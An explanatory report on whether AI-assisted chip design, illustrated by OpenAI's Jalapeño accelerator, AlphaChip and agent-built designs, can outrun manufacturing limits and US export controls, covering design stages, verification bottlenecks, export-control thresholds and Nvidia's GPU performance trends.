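# Can faster AI-driven chip design outrun export controls in the race for AI computing power?

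## What has to happen before a new AI chip adds to anyone's computing power?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, and the computing power they get ("compute") limits how large a model they can train and how many customers they can serve. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries.

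AI systems have begun to help design such chips. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken an accelerator named Jalapeño from initial design to the factory in nine months, and that OpenAI's models had sped up parts of the work. If design becomes that fast, a company or country might hope to make up for a shortage of factories or a refused export licence by designing new chips. Whether it can depends on everything else that has to happen before a new chip adds computing power.

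### From architecture to data centre

Engineers first choose the chip's architecture, which sets how much arithmetic, memory and communication the chip will contain, and for which workloads. They then write the chip's logic as code at the register-transfer level (RTL). In verification, they simulate this code and look for departures from the specification. Software translates the RTL into logic gates, and the physical design team places and wires them. After final checks, the team sends the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, in a step called tape-out. Electronic design automation (EDA) software supports all of these steps. The course notes in Harvard Edge's *Week 11 Part 1* (2024) show that the process can loop, since a bug found in verification sends engineers back to the RTL. Each repetition can take months and cost millions of dollars, so teams check the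 design extensively before tape-out.

The foundry builds the circuits on silicon wafers, each of which holds many dies, the rectangles that become processors. Technicians then probe the dies electrically so that only good ones go on to packaging, as described in Texas Instruments' *Expanding our back-end manufacturing to support customer growth*. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a single base. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and nearly every major AI chip uses its packaging process, CoWoS, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, dominate memory.

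Several companies share this work. For the Jalapeño chip, OpenAI designed the architecture and Broadcom turned it into a layout that can be manufactured. TSMC makes the chip and the Canadian company Celestica builds the servers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Published figures for the design stages are rough. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a commentary from an analyst firm, lists architecture, RTL, verification and physical design as each taking multiple quarters. It describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast, so the stages must overlap. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time. Synopsys' *Neuchips achieves rapid AI accelerator chip development in 18 months* puts the norm at three to four years, but Synopsys sells design software and has an interest in making the norm look slow.

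Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who visited OpenAI's laboratories, count about 16 months from the first hiring of the team to tape-out. That is still very quick, but it is probably a fairer figure than nine months to compare with HotHardware's two to three years, which start at the concept.

The available time ranges for the factory stages describe chips in general. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and can take more than six months. *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*, a guide from the staffing firm ALKU, gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced wafers and up to 26 weeks for the whole process, including delivery. AnySilicon estimates one to three weeks for packaging, but that covers simple packages without HBM. Leading AI chips probably take at least as long as the upper end of each range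 because they use complex processes and stacked memory.

Chips that cross a border may then need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. An exporter must show, among other things, that the sale will not delay any US orders, and a US laboratory must test samples before the chips leave. The rule does not set a processing time. For some weaker chips that are not meant for data centres, exporters can notify BIS and wait 25 days, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

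| Stage | Who does it | Usual time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | AI company or chip designer | Quarters | Futurum Group |
| RTL | Chip designer | Quarters | Futurum Group |
| Verification | Chip designer, with EDA software | Quarters | Futurum Group |
| Physical layout | Chip designer or a partner such as Broadcom | Quarters | Futurum Group |
| Tape-out (end of design) | Designer hands over to foundry | 18–24 months after concept is fast; 2–3 years is usual | Futurum Group; HotHardware |
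| Wafer processing | Foundry, such as TSMC | About 12 weeks; 14–20 for advanced processes | ALKU |
| Packaging with HBM | Foundry or packaging company; memory makers supply HBM | 1–3 weeks for simple packages; longer with HBM | AnySilicon for simple packages |
| Testing | Foundry, packaging company or test house | 2–4 weeks for wafer test; 4–8 weeks for final assembly and test together | AnySilicon; ECIA |
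| Volume production | Foundry, memory makers, packaging company | Continuous on existing lines; 2–4 years or more if it needs a new factory | CNAS |
| Export licence, where required | Exporter applies, BIS decides | No time stated for H200-class chips; 25 days' notice for some weaker chips | Bureau of Industry and Security; Mondaq |
| Data centre | Server maker and data-centre operator | For Jalapeño, about 6 months from working samples to planned first use | OpenAI |

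Jalapeño allows a rough check on the later rows. Shan and colleagues date the start of the work to mid-2024, which puts tape-out in about autumn 2025. OpenAI had samples running in its laboratory by June 2026 and plans the first deployment by the end of that year. The gap between tape-out and the first useful work is thus more than a year, longer than the nine months of design, and faster design would not shorten it. A gap of that length is plausible because a new design usually goes through the factory twice, once for samples and again for volume, and each trip can take up to 26 weeks.

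### Delay and throughput

The durations in the table are delays, or how long a company will wait for one new chip. Throughput is the number of chips that arrive each year. People often confuse the two, which makes the case for faster design look much stronger.

An imaginary production line that finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with each wafer spending four months inside, has 40,000 wafers in process at any moment. If engineers cut the four months to three and the line still starts 10,000 wafers a month, customers receive their first wafers a month sooner. The line also releases 10,000 extra wafers once, as the stock in process shrinks to 30,000, and then goes back to finishing 10,000 a month. According to EmbeddedRelated, a real fab can even bring its cycle time (the time each wafer spends in production) close to the minimum quite easily by lowering its production rate, but a fab with more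 orders than it can fill has little reason to do so.

Faster design works in a similar way, except that the gain is only the new chip's improvement over the old one. Suppose the same line, running 10,000 wafers a month, makes an old chip that provides 1 unit of computing per wafer, and a new design would provide 1.5. Manufacturing and installation take a year after tape-out, so the new chip replaces the old one in month 36 if design takes 24 months, or in month 21 if it takes 9. Over those 15 months, the faster team gains half a unit on each of 150,000 wafers, or 75,000 units, which equals five months' output of the new chip. From month 36 on, both teams get 15,000 units a month.

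So the gain is real, but it depends on the new design providing 1.5 times as much computing power per wafer. If the new design were no better per wafer than the old one, having it 15 months earlier would add nothing to total computing power. The gain also happens only once unless later designs arrive early too. A team that shortened every design cycle and found a similar improvement each time would pull steadily ahead on the same number of wafers. Designing chips faster would not by itself ensure that a team could keep finding such improvements.

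### What makes a constraint binding

A binding constraint is the input that currently limits total output, so adding more of any other input doesn't help. In a hypothetical year, the world has enough processor wafers for 1.2 million AI chips, enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 1.0 million, packaging capacity for 1.3 million and data-centre power for 1.5 million. Every working chip needs all four, so companies can put only 1.0 million chips to work, and HBM is the binding constraint. Ten percent more HBM would add 100,000 working chips, while 50 percent more packaging capacity would add none. Once there is enough HBM for 1.2 million chips, wafers become the binding constraint, and further investment in memory adds no more working chips.

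In symbols, with *p* for the computing power of one chip:

computing power added = *p* × min(wafers, HBM, packaging, power)

Each term in the brackets is the number of chips that one input allows. Design is not one of these inputs, but a better design raises *p* or lets a wafer or a stack of memory serve more chips. A faster design process brings those improvements sooner. Good design therefore still has value during an HBM shortage, but a design team cannot replace the missing memory just by working faster.

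A licence limits how many chips a particular buyer can import. If a Chinese company in this imaginary year wants 300,000 foreign chips but holds licences for 100,000, it can import only 100,000, even if the world produces more HBM. The other 200,000 chips can go to other buyers who are waiting for them. CNAS describes such a case from March 2026, when sales of the H200 to China stalled and Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, which American firms had ordered.

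The constraint also changes over time. According to CNAS, advanced packaging was the main limit in 2023, electric power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and production of the chips themselves became the tightest limit in 2026. Companies differ even within a year. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that theirs had shifted from power to chips.

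### The layers of US control

US export controls now apply to most stages of the path. The oldest controls cover finished chips, and since October 2023 they have also applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Controls on chipmaking tools include the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Since December 2024, they can also apply to a tool that a foreign company built abroad if it contains a US-origin chip, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.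 For design software, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers programs "specially designed" for developing or producing controlled chips, a narrower class than electronic design automation (EDA) software as a whole. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened checks on foundry services.

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its foundry controls and extended its rules to remote access, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). US rules presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips until the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise. According to National Law Review (2026), the new rule removes two ways of rebutting that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is in China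 or another listed country, and such a designer now generally needs approval or authorisation. Remote access means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. BIS had earlier advised that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Several of these rules rest on one measure, total processing performance (TPP):

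TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The regulations count each multiply-accumulate step (multiply two numbers, add a third) as two operations because the industry does. Data sheet figures normally include this doubling already. Under the technical note reproduced by Gomsa (2026), a chip that works at several bit lengths is rated by its highest TPP, and only its speed on dense matrices counts, without the gain from skipping zeros ("sparsity").

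That last condition matters for Nvidia's H100 because the advertised speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second assumes sparsity. Lockwood's reference page, which lists both figures, gives 1,978.9 trillion for dense matrices. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) gives the main control threshold as 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP. A second test relates performance to the chip's physical size, to stop buyers from combining many small chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is under the ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review. The remote-access rule applies above a total of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI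 Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts that to about 750 H100s, which agrees with the arithmetic here.

### Three rival answers

One view is that design limits frontier computing power. Futurum Group treats Jalapeño's nine months as a new pace for hardware development in general, and *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes teams under heavy pressure to cut validation from years to months. On this view, the slow step is getting improvements into silicon, and whoever shortens it gets more improvements. This holds only if new designs frequently bring large gains per wafer.

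One answer is fabrication, because some companies already have good designs but cannot get them made. CNAS recounts that Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it, and designing chips faster would not have got them more. Another answer is licensing, because however many chips the world produces, a Chinese company gets only the foreign chips that Washington allows, plus whatever it can smuggle, rent or make at home.

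These answers may all be right about different firms. An American company with access to TSMC needs no export licence to fill a data centre at home, but it has to wait for wafers and memory. For a company in China, a shortage of domestic chips is partly a result of licensing, because the controls on tools and HBM also hold back Chinese factories. Design is one of the few inputs that such a company still largely controls. Faster design could therefore help it more than it helps its American rivals, provided that its foundries can manufacture the designs.

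## How much faster has AI made chip design?

Companies say that one AI-assisted chip design took nine months, another two weeks and a third 12 hours, but these achievements are very different. Google's data centres have for years used large numbers of TPUs that AI helped to lay out, while the 12-hour processor exists only as a computer file. A chip in service is much better evidence than a design that nobody has manufactured, because it has passed tests that no simulation covers.

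### AlphaChip and the tools already in use

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues at Google described a floorplanning method in *Nature*. Floorplanning is the part of physical design in which engineers decide where to place a chip's large blocks, many of them memories. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score.

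AlphaChip places the blocks on a grid one at a time. After the last block, a conventional algorithm fills in the small logic cells, and the program scores the result by estimated wire length, density and how crowded the wiring is. Shorter wires generally make a chip faster and reduce its power use. The program repeats this many times, and it can be trained on blocks from earlier chips before starting a new one. The Google team reported that AlphaChip produced floorplans in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of human engineers.

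Other researchers disputed this. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's partial code and the published description. In their tests, it usually did worse than a commercial tool, and usually worse than simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had left out the practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested on outdated manufacturing processes.

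The complaint about practice is serious because learning from earlier chips was the method's main attraction. Outsiders cannot settle the matter on Google's own TPU blocks, which the company keeps private, but Google did keep using the tool. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had been used on the previous three generations of TPUs. That is good evidence that the method produces usable layouts for chips in volume production, but it does not show that older tools would have done worse.

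AlphaChip cut floorplanning from months to hours, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, so it has a reason to overstate the gain. Floorplanning is only one step of physical design, and AlphaChip doesn't write or check a chip's logic.

EDA vendors sell similar tools. An engineer sets the constraints and targets, and the software tries many layouts and learns from earlier runs. Tom's Hardware reports that by 2024 Cadence and Synopsys had each announced that their AI tools had contributed to hundreds of finished designs. Nvidia trains models on its own RTL and engineering documents, which no outside vendor can see, though the company distinguishes this from autonomous chip design. The EDA vendors now want to offer agents that run several tools in sequence and act on the results. Synopsys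 plans to make one such product, Autopilot, generally available by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). AI tools have long been used to optimise real chips, but they have almost no track record of working autonomously.

### Nine months for Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of AI helping with most of a chip's design, and working samples exist. The development time is less clear. OpenAI summarised its June announcement with the phrase "from design to production in nine months", but in the body of the announcement the nine months end at tape-out, before manufacturing begins.

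The nine-month count also starts late. OpenAI's engineers presented the chip in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an industry conference. According to ServeTheHome's live report of the talk, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months run from the first RTL, and the team already had an architecture concept in late 2024. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, gave more dates in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. The following timeline combines these sources with the account by Shan and colleagues.

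| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL | Nine months counted back from tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | First chips come online | Tom's Hardware |
| August 2026 | A revised version, B0, is still in the factory | Shan and colleagues |
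| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | OpenAI |
| 2027, mostly towards the end | Planned volume production | Shan and colleagues |

Ho says the old norm was 18 months to two years. If that range is also measured from the first RTL, his team took half the usual time or a little less. The design took about a year from the architecture concept, roughly half of HotHardware's lower figure of two years.

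In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI credits its models with exploring implementations, shortening the loops between design, measurement and verification, and optimising arithmetic circuits. Its engineers used an internal model with XLS, a hardware description language, and could still make major changes on the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome. OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the architecture.

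The models also helped after the chips came back. A new accelerator needs kernels, the small programs that run each mathematical operation efficiently, and a shortage of good kernels can leave a finished chip idle. OpenAI says its team used AI to bring three unplanned open-weight models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This work saved time after tape-out, so it does not explain the nine months.

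At Hot Chips, OpenAI also gave figures for how much AI had improved individual circuits. They describe the quality of the circuits and not the speed of the work. Tom's Hardware lists five of them, each against a human baseline:

- A multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format, improved by 56 percent.
- A block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers improved by 21 percent.
- A 32-bit accumulator, which keeps running totals, improved by 10 percent.
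- The matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in an AI model, shrank by 10 percent in area.
- The SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, shrank by 8 percent in area.

Only the last two figures have a clear meaning. The other three are gains in power, performance and area (PPA), and neither Tom's Hardware nor ServeTheHome specifies which of these improved. Shan and colleagues add that the AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and power than the initial ones, but that OpenAI did not state the exact test conditions. The 56 percent applies only to one small circuit, and even the 10 percent cut in the matrix units shrinks the whole die by less than 10 percent.

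The finished chip seems to be good. OpenAI reports that it does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at peak throughput. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, though Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in its laboratory. They think the right comparison is Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. The results suggest that the team did not sacrifice quality to design the chip quickly. But they are weak evidence of how much AI contributed, because most of the advantage could come from an architecture that people chose.

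### How much of the speed came from AI?

OpenAI had other advantages. Its partner Broadcom reuses logic across many customers' chips, which Tom's Hardware says can also shorten the work. Reuters had written about the partnership the year before it reported that OpenAI's design team had grown from 20 to 40 people, according to *Openai in house chip development*, a copy of an item from The Verge on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Shan and colleagues are convinced that AI sped up the design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Ho also stresses the quality of his engineers.

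Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once gave a much smaller estimate of the models' contribution. *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Briefly's summary of a Business Insider article, reports him as saying that the models shortened the schedule by weeks and found about 20 improvements that would have taken people another month. Human experts had expected many of the other improvements. Compared with Ho's baseline, the team saved at least nine months. If Brockman's estimate covers most of what the models did before tape-out, most of the saving came from something other than the models. They may also have helped in ways he did not count, such as faster verification, but OpenAI's two posts on the chip don't estimate how long the same team would have taken without them.

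One date in Ho's interview does not fit the others. He says work with the models began in November 2025, the month in which Shan and colleagues place the tape-out. He may have misspoken or been thinking of the revised version. If the date were right for the original chip, AI could hardly have shortened its design.

A second chip would be a better test, because the team would no longer be new and could be compared with its own first attempt. In August 2026, nine months after the first tape-out, OpenAI described its second generation as "deep in development" and its third as taking shape, but gave no date for either. OpenAI may have started the second chip later, since its engineers were also testing the first and preparing B0, which improves performance per watt by about 25 percent. Still, it has not shown that it can tape out a new generation every nine months. First deployments will be small,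 and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects greater capacity only in 2027.

OpenAI has since made a similar claim about AMD's next flagship GPU. In November 2026 it said that its models had rewritten RTL for the chip and improved its power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. OpenAI says the work did a year's worth of conventional design in less than five months. The 14 percent figure is the best result, and the gains on AMD's CPUs were in single digits. The claim matters because AMD sells GPUs in volume and its experienced designers had given the models a strong starting point. Evidence from AMD's engineers or from the finished GPU would make it more convincing.

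### Redwood, VerCore and other designs without production silicon

The shortest design times come from projects that have not been through production. Some have at least reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design is sent for manufacture. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents on evenings and weekends, went from empty code repositories to tape-out in five weeks. The design went onto a community shuttle, a production run in which many small projects share the cost of a wafer. This is remarkable for one person, but such a chip is far simpler than a data-centre accelerator, and tape-out does not show that it works.

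Earlier academic projects stopped at similar points. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reviews research on language models that write RTL or operate design tools. The review found work that ended in simulation, on a demonstration board or in a shuttle chip, but none with a record of use in deployed chips.

Redwood, from the startup Architect Labs, is an accelerator for robots, drones and other small devices. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), reports that an AI system then produced the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and kernels in under two weeks without human help. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can change by loading a new file. Its speed is 250 MHz, according to *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s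 Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026).

Architect Labs claims that its Redwood chip has 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The Nvidia figure was measured on the actual product, but Architect Labs used measurements from its FPGA to calculate how Redwood would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process. Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Nvidia has also announced a successor for the first half of 2027 that it says will double the current model's inference performance.

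In *Redwood*, the company reports that its tests reached 95 percent coverage of every block. Coverage measures how much of the code, or how many of the listed situations, the tests have exercised. It does not show that 95 percent of the chip's behaviour is correct, and it leaves out any situation that nobody thought to list. The company also reports that the system could check a change to the specification and redeploy the design in under 48 hours. This is possible because an FPGA can load a new file at once, whereas the same change to a finished chip would require another manufacturing run.

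VerCore is a smaller design at an earlier stage. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the startup Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor and had a complete layout 12 hours later. In simulation the processor ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz specified. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, about the level of an Intel Celeron from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and the layout can't be manufactured as it stands, because the agent used ASAP7, a 7-nanometre design kit made for teaching and research. Without its caches, VerCore covers 2,809 square micrometres, so by area alone more than 250,000 copies would fit on a die of 800 square millimetres. That is roughly the largest die that current lithography allows, and so about the size of Jalapeño's.

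How the agent found its mistakes is more useful to know than its benchmark score. In one test, the processor jumped to a new address but still carried out an instruction from the path it had left. The agent ran the same program on Spike, a reference simulator for this type of processor, and compared every value the two wrote. The fourth value differed, and the agent traced the fault to logic that should have discarded the old instruction. This method works well because Spike always gives the right answer. A company designing a new kind of accelerator has no such simulator to compare against until someone builds one.

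Krishna and colleagues at Verkor also report other weaknesses. The models sometimes treated RTL as ordinary software, in which lines run one after another, although the circuits it describes work in parallel. In one case the agent worked on the assumption that fewer dependent lines of code would make the chip faster. It also needed a very exact specification and sometimes produced a much slower processor when one requirement was missing. The team concludes that experienced architects must still guide such systems. Verkor sells the tool, and the team predicts that the most complex designs will nevertheless be taped out in three to six months.

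Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a larger result. In about 80 hours, a new version of the agent designed VerTQ, a block that compresses an AI model's working memory and performs part of its inference. The agent mapped the block to an FPGA at 125 MHz. VerTQ is still a small part of an accelerator, and would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process. The agent also had human instructions to leave out all error handling, which made the job easier. Because the team had few simulation servers, it ran the full test with a real language model on a context of only 64 tokens (a few dozen words), rather than the 32,000 it would have liked to test.

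Ricursive and Cognichip make even larger promises with less published evidence. Sequoia Capital presents cutting chip design from two or three years to days as a goal for Ricursive. *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the company's claims that its software can reduce months of design work to days and that it has taken part in more than 40 customer projects. Its customers include Renesas and SiTime. Cognichip's main example is a test with an unnamed chip designer that started from an existing 55-page specification of the chip's internal structure. Much of the architects' work was therefore complete before the test began.

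### How well do language models write and check RTL?

Benchmarks allow a comparison that doesn't depend on one company's project. The best models solve nearly 88 percent of the problems in VerilogEval at the first attempt, according to *RTL-BenchLS* (2026). In VerilogEval, models write short pieces of RTL in Verilog, the most common language for it, and the benchmark runs tests on their answers. These tasks are small compared with a real chip, where many modules must work together. If a model had an independent 88 percent chance of getting each of 20 modules right, it would get all 20 right only about 8 percent of the time. In practice, agents test and repair their work, so their success depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

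Models have scored much lower on harder benchmarks. In 2025 Nvidia researchers published Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems, a set of 783 tasks written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models then available solved no more than 34 percent of its code-generation problems at the first attempt, and verification was among the most difficult areas for agents. Current models would probably do better, but the gap between 88 and 34 percent suggests that short exercises can overstate design ability.

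OpenAI tested its models by asking them to increase the throughput of two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. A design scored no points if it failed to work or took up more than 16 times the original area. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best, Tom's Hardware reports. The models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they improved the existing code, but a company that has already tested its code thoroughly may not want to replace it.

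In verification, researchers have made more progress in producing tests than in proving that the tests are sufficient. *AgentDV* (2026) presents an agent that writes tests, discards those that do not run, measures which lines and branches of the RTL the remaining tests exercise, and writes more. With each of three language models, the agent covered substantially more of the RTL than a single request to the same model did. But many systems of this kind also use a language model to write the reference that defines the correct answer. If the model misinterprets the specification, it can put the same mistake into both the design and the reference, and the test will pass.

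*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, also finds that a design can pass a finite set of tests without meeting its full intent, and that researchers have hardly evaluated these methods on AI accelerators. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) says that conventional tools, which always give the same answer for the same input, remain essential for checking what the models produce.

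### Which stages have become shorter?

Writing RTL has probably sped up the most. Agents can produce in hours what used to take engineers weeks, and Jalapeño shows that RTL written with AI help can lead to a working chip. Floorplanning and circuit optimisation have also become faster, and the evidence includes TPUs in volume production. Software for a new chip also arrives sooner. People still do most of the architecture work in all of these projects, and nobody has shown a comparable time saving there.

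Verification has changed less than RTL writing, and it is the larger job. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that it accounts for more than half of the total spending on a design. AI can write tests and find the causes of failures more quickly, but the simulations themselves are slow and need many servers, as the short test of VerTQ showed. This limits the total saving through a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a project becomes *s* times as fast, then:

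new duration = old duration × (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

Suppose a 24-month project spends 4 months on writing RTL, 12 on verification and 8 on everything else, with no overlap. If AI makes writing RTL ten times as fast, the project still takes 20.4 months. If AI also makes verification three times as fast, the total falls to 12.4 months. Halving the schedule therefore requires much faster verification, and doing less verification to save time is a serious risk.

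### Why a late bug costs months

After tape-out, a chip designer usually cannot correct a bug with an update, as a software company can. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (2026), the foundry turns the layout into photomasks, the patterned plates used to print each layer, and then produces engineering samples that customers must approve before mass production. Krishna and colleagues put the price of a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip at more than $30 million.

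When sample chips malfunction, engineers first have to locate the fault, which is harder than in simulation because they cannot observe every signal inside a finished chip. They then correct the RTL, repeat the layout and checks, order new masks and wait for new wafers. Sometimes they can work around the fault in firmware, or save time by changing only the upper layers of wiring. Otherwise, a mistake that an agent could have corrected within an hour in simulation can delay the chip by half a year. Jalapeño's first chips came online about six months after tape-out, and AI could have shortened very little of that time.

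This is why cutting verification short is rarely worth it. If stopping tests early saves a team two months, but a second manufacturing run would delay the chip by eight months in total, the team gains time on average only if the shortcut raises the probability of a second run by less than 25 percentage points. That calculation excludes the cost of new masks. For a large company, lost sales can cost far more than the masks. Nvidia had to change a mask for its Blackwell GPU in 2024 because too few of the chips worked, and Sequoia Capital cites reports from that August that a delay of several months could cost the company more than $10 billion in revenue in 2025.

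## How much more computing can a better design get from the same wafer?

A company that designs its next chip in half the time gets the chip sooner, but it gets more computing from each wafer only if the chip is better. Performance per wafer is the product of three numbers:

performance per wafer = dies per wafer × yield × performance per die

Designers can get more computing from a wafer by shrinking each die so that more fit, adding spare circuits so that a die with a small defect still works, or fitting more arithmetic into the same area. A finer manufacturing process also helps, so only a comparison between chips made on the same process shows how much design alone contributed.

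### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's K20X GPU of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations per second when running AI models. Ten years later, the H100 could do 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided that gain among four sources.

| Source of the gain | What changed | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | From 32-bit to 8-bit numbers | About 16 |
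| Complex instructions | One instruction starts many calculations | About 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | From 28 to 5 nanometres | About 2.5 |
| Sparsity | The chip skips some zeros | About 2 |

Shorter numbers helped so much because a multiplier, like long multiplication on paper, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the circuit to about a quarter of its size, as Reiner Pope, head of the chip startup MatX, explains in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Chip design from the bottom up*. Dally's figures, for an older process, are 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 282 for an 8-bit integer one. The Next Platform split the same gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture. It seems to have counted the fall in bits, while Dally counted the fall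 in circuit size.

Complex instructions reduce the share of energy a chip spends on work other than arithmetic. Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. In Dally's example, this overhead takes 30 picojoules of energy, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules that a 16-bit multiply-and-add uses. Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. For 8-bit integers, that cut the overhead to 16 percent of the energy used for the arithmetic.

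The gain from sparsity is less dependable. Nvidia's hardware skips zeros only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and many models don't fit that pattern.

Dally credits finer processes with a factor of 2.5, which probably understates their contribution. Tensor cores need a lot of transistors, and finer processes let Nvidia fit many more on a die. Without those processes, Nvidia's engineers could not have got the full factor of 400 from the other three sources. This is a problem for Chinese designers who have to use older processes.

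### The record of 102 GPUs

Dally's total mixes number formats, so a chip appears faster when it does easier arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, analysed the formats separately. They collected the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds in place of 16-bit ones for the earlier years.

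| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Price at launch | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | About 15 years |

The fastest GPUs of each year improved more quickly, by 68.7 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 190-fold over a decade. Dally's thousandfold gain falls to 250-fold without sparsity and the step from 16 to 8 bits. The two figures therefore agree fairly well, and Nvidia's progress was very fast even without shorter numbers.

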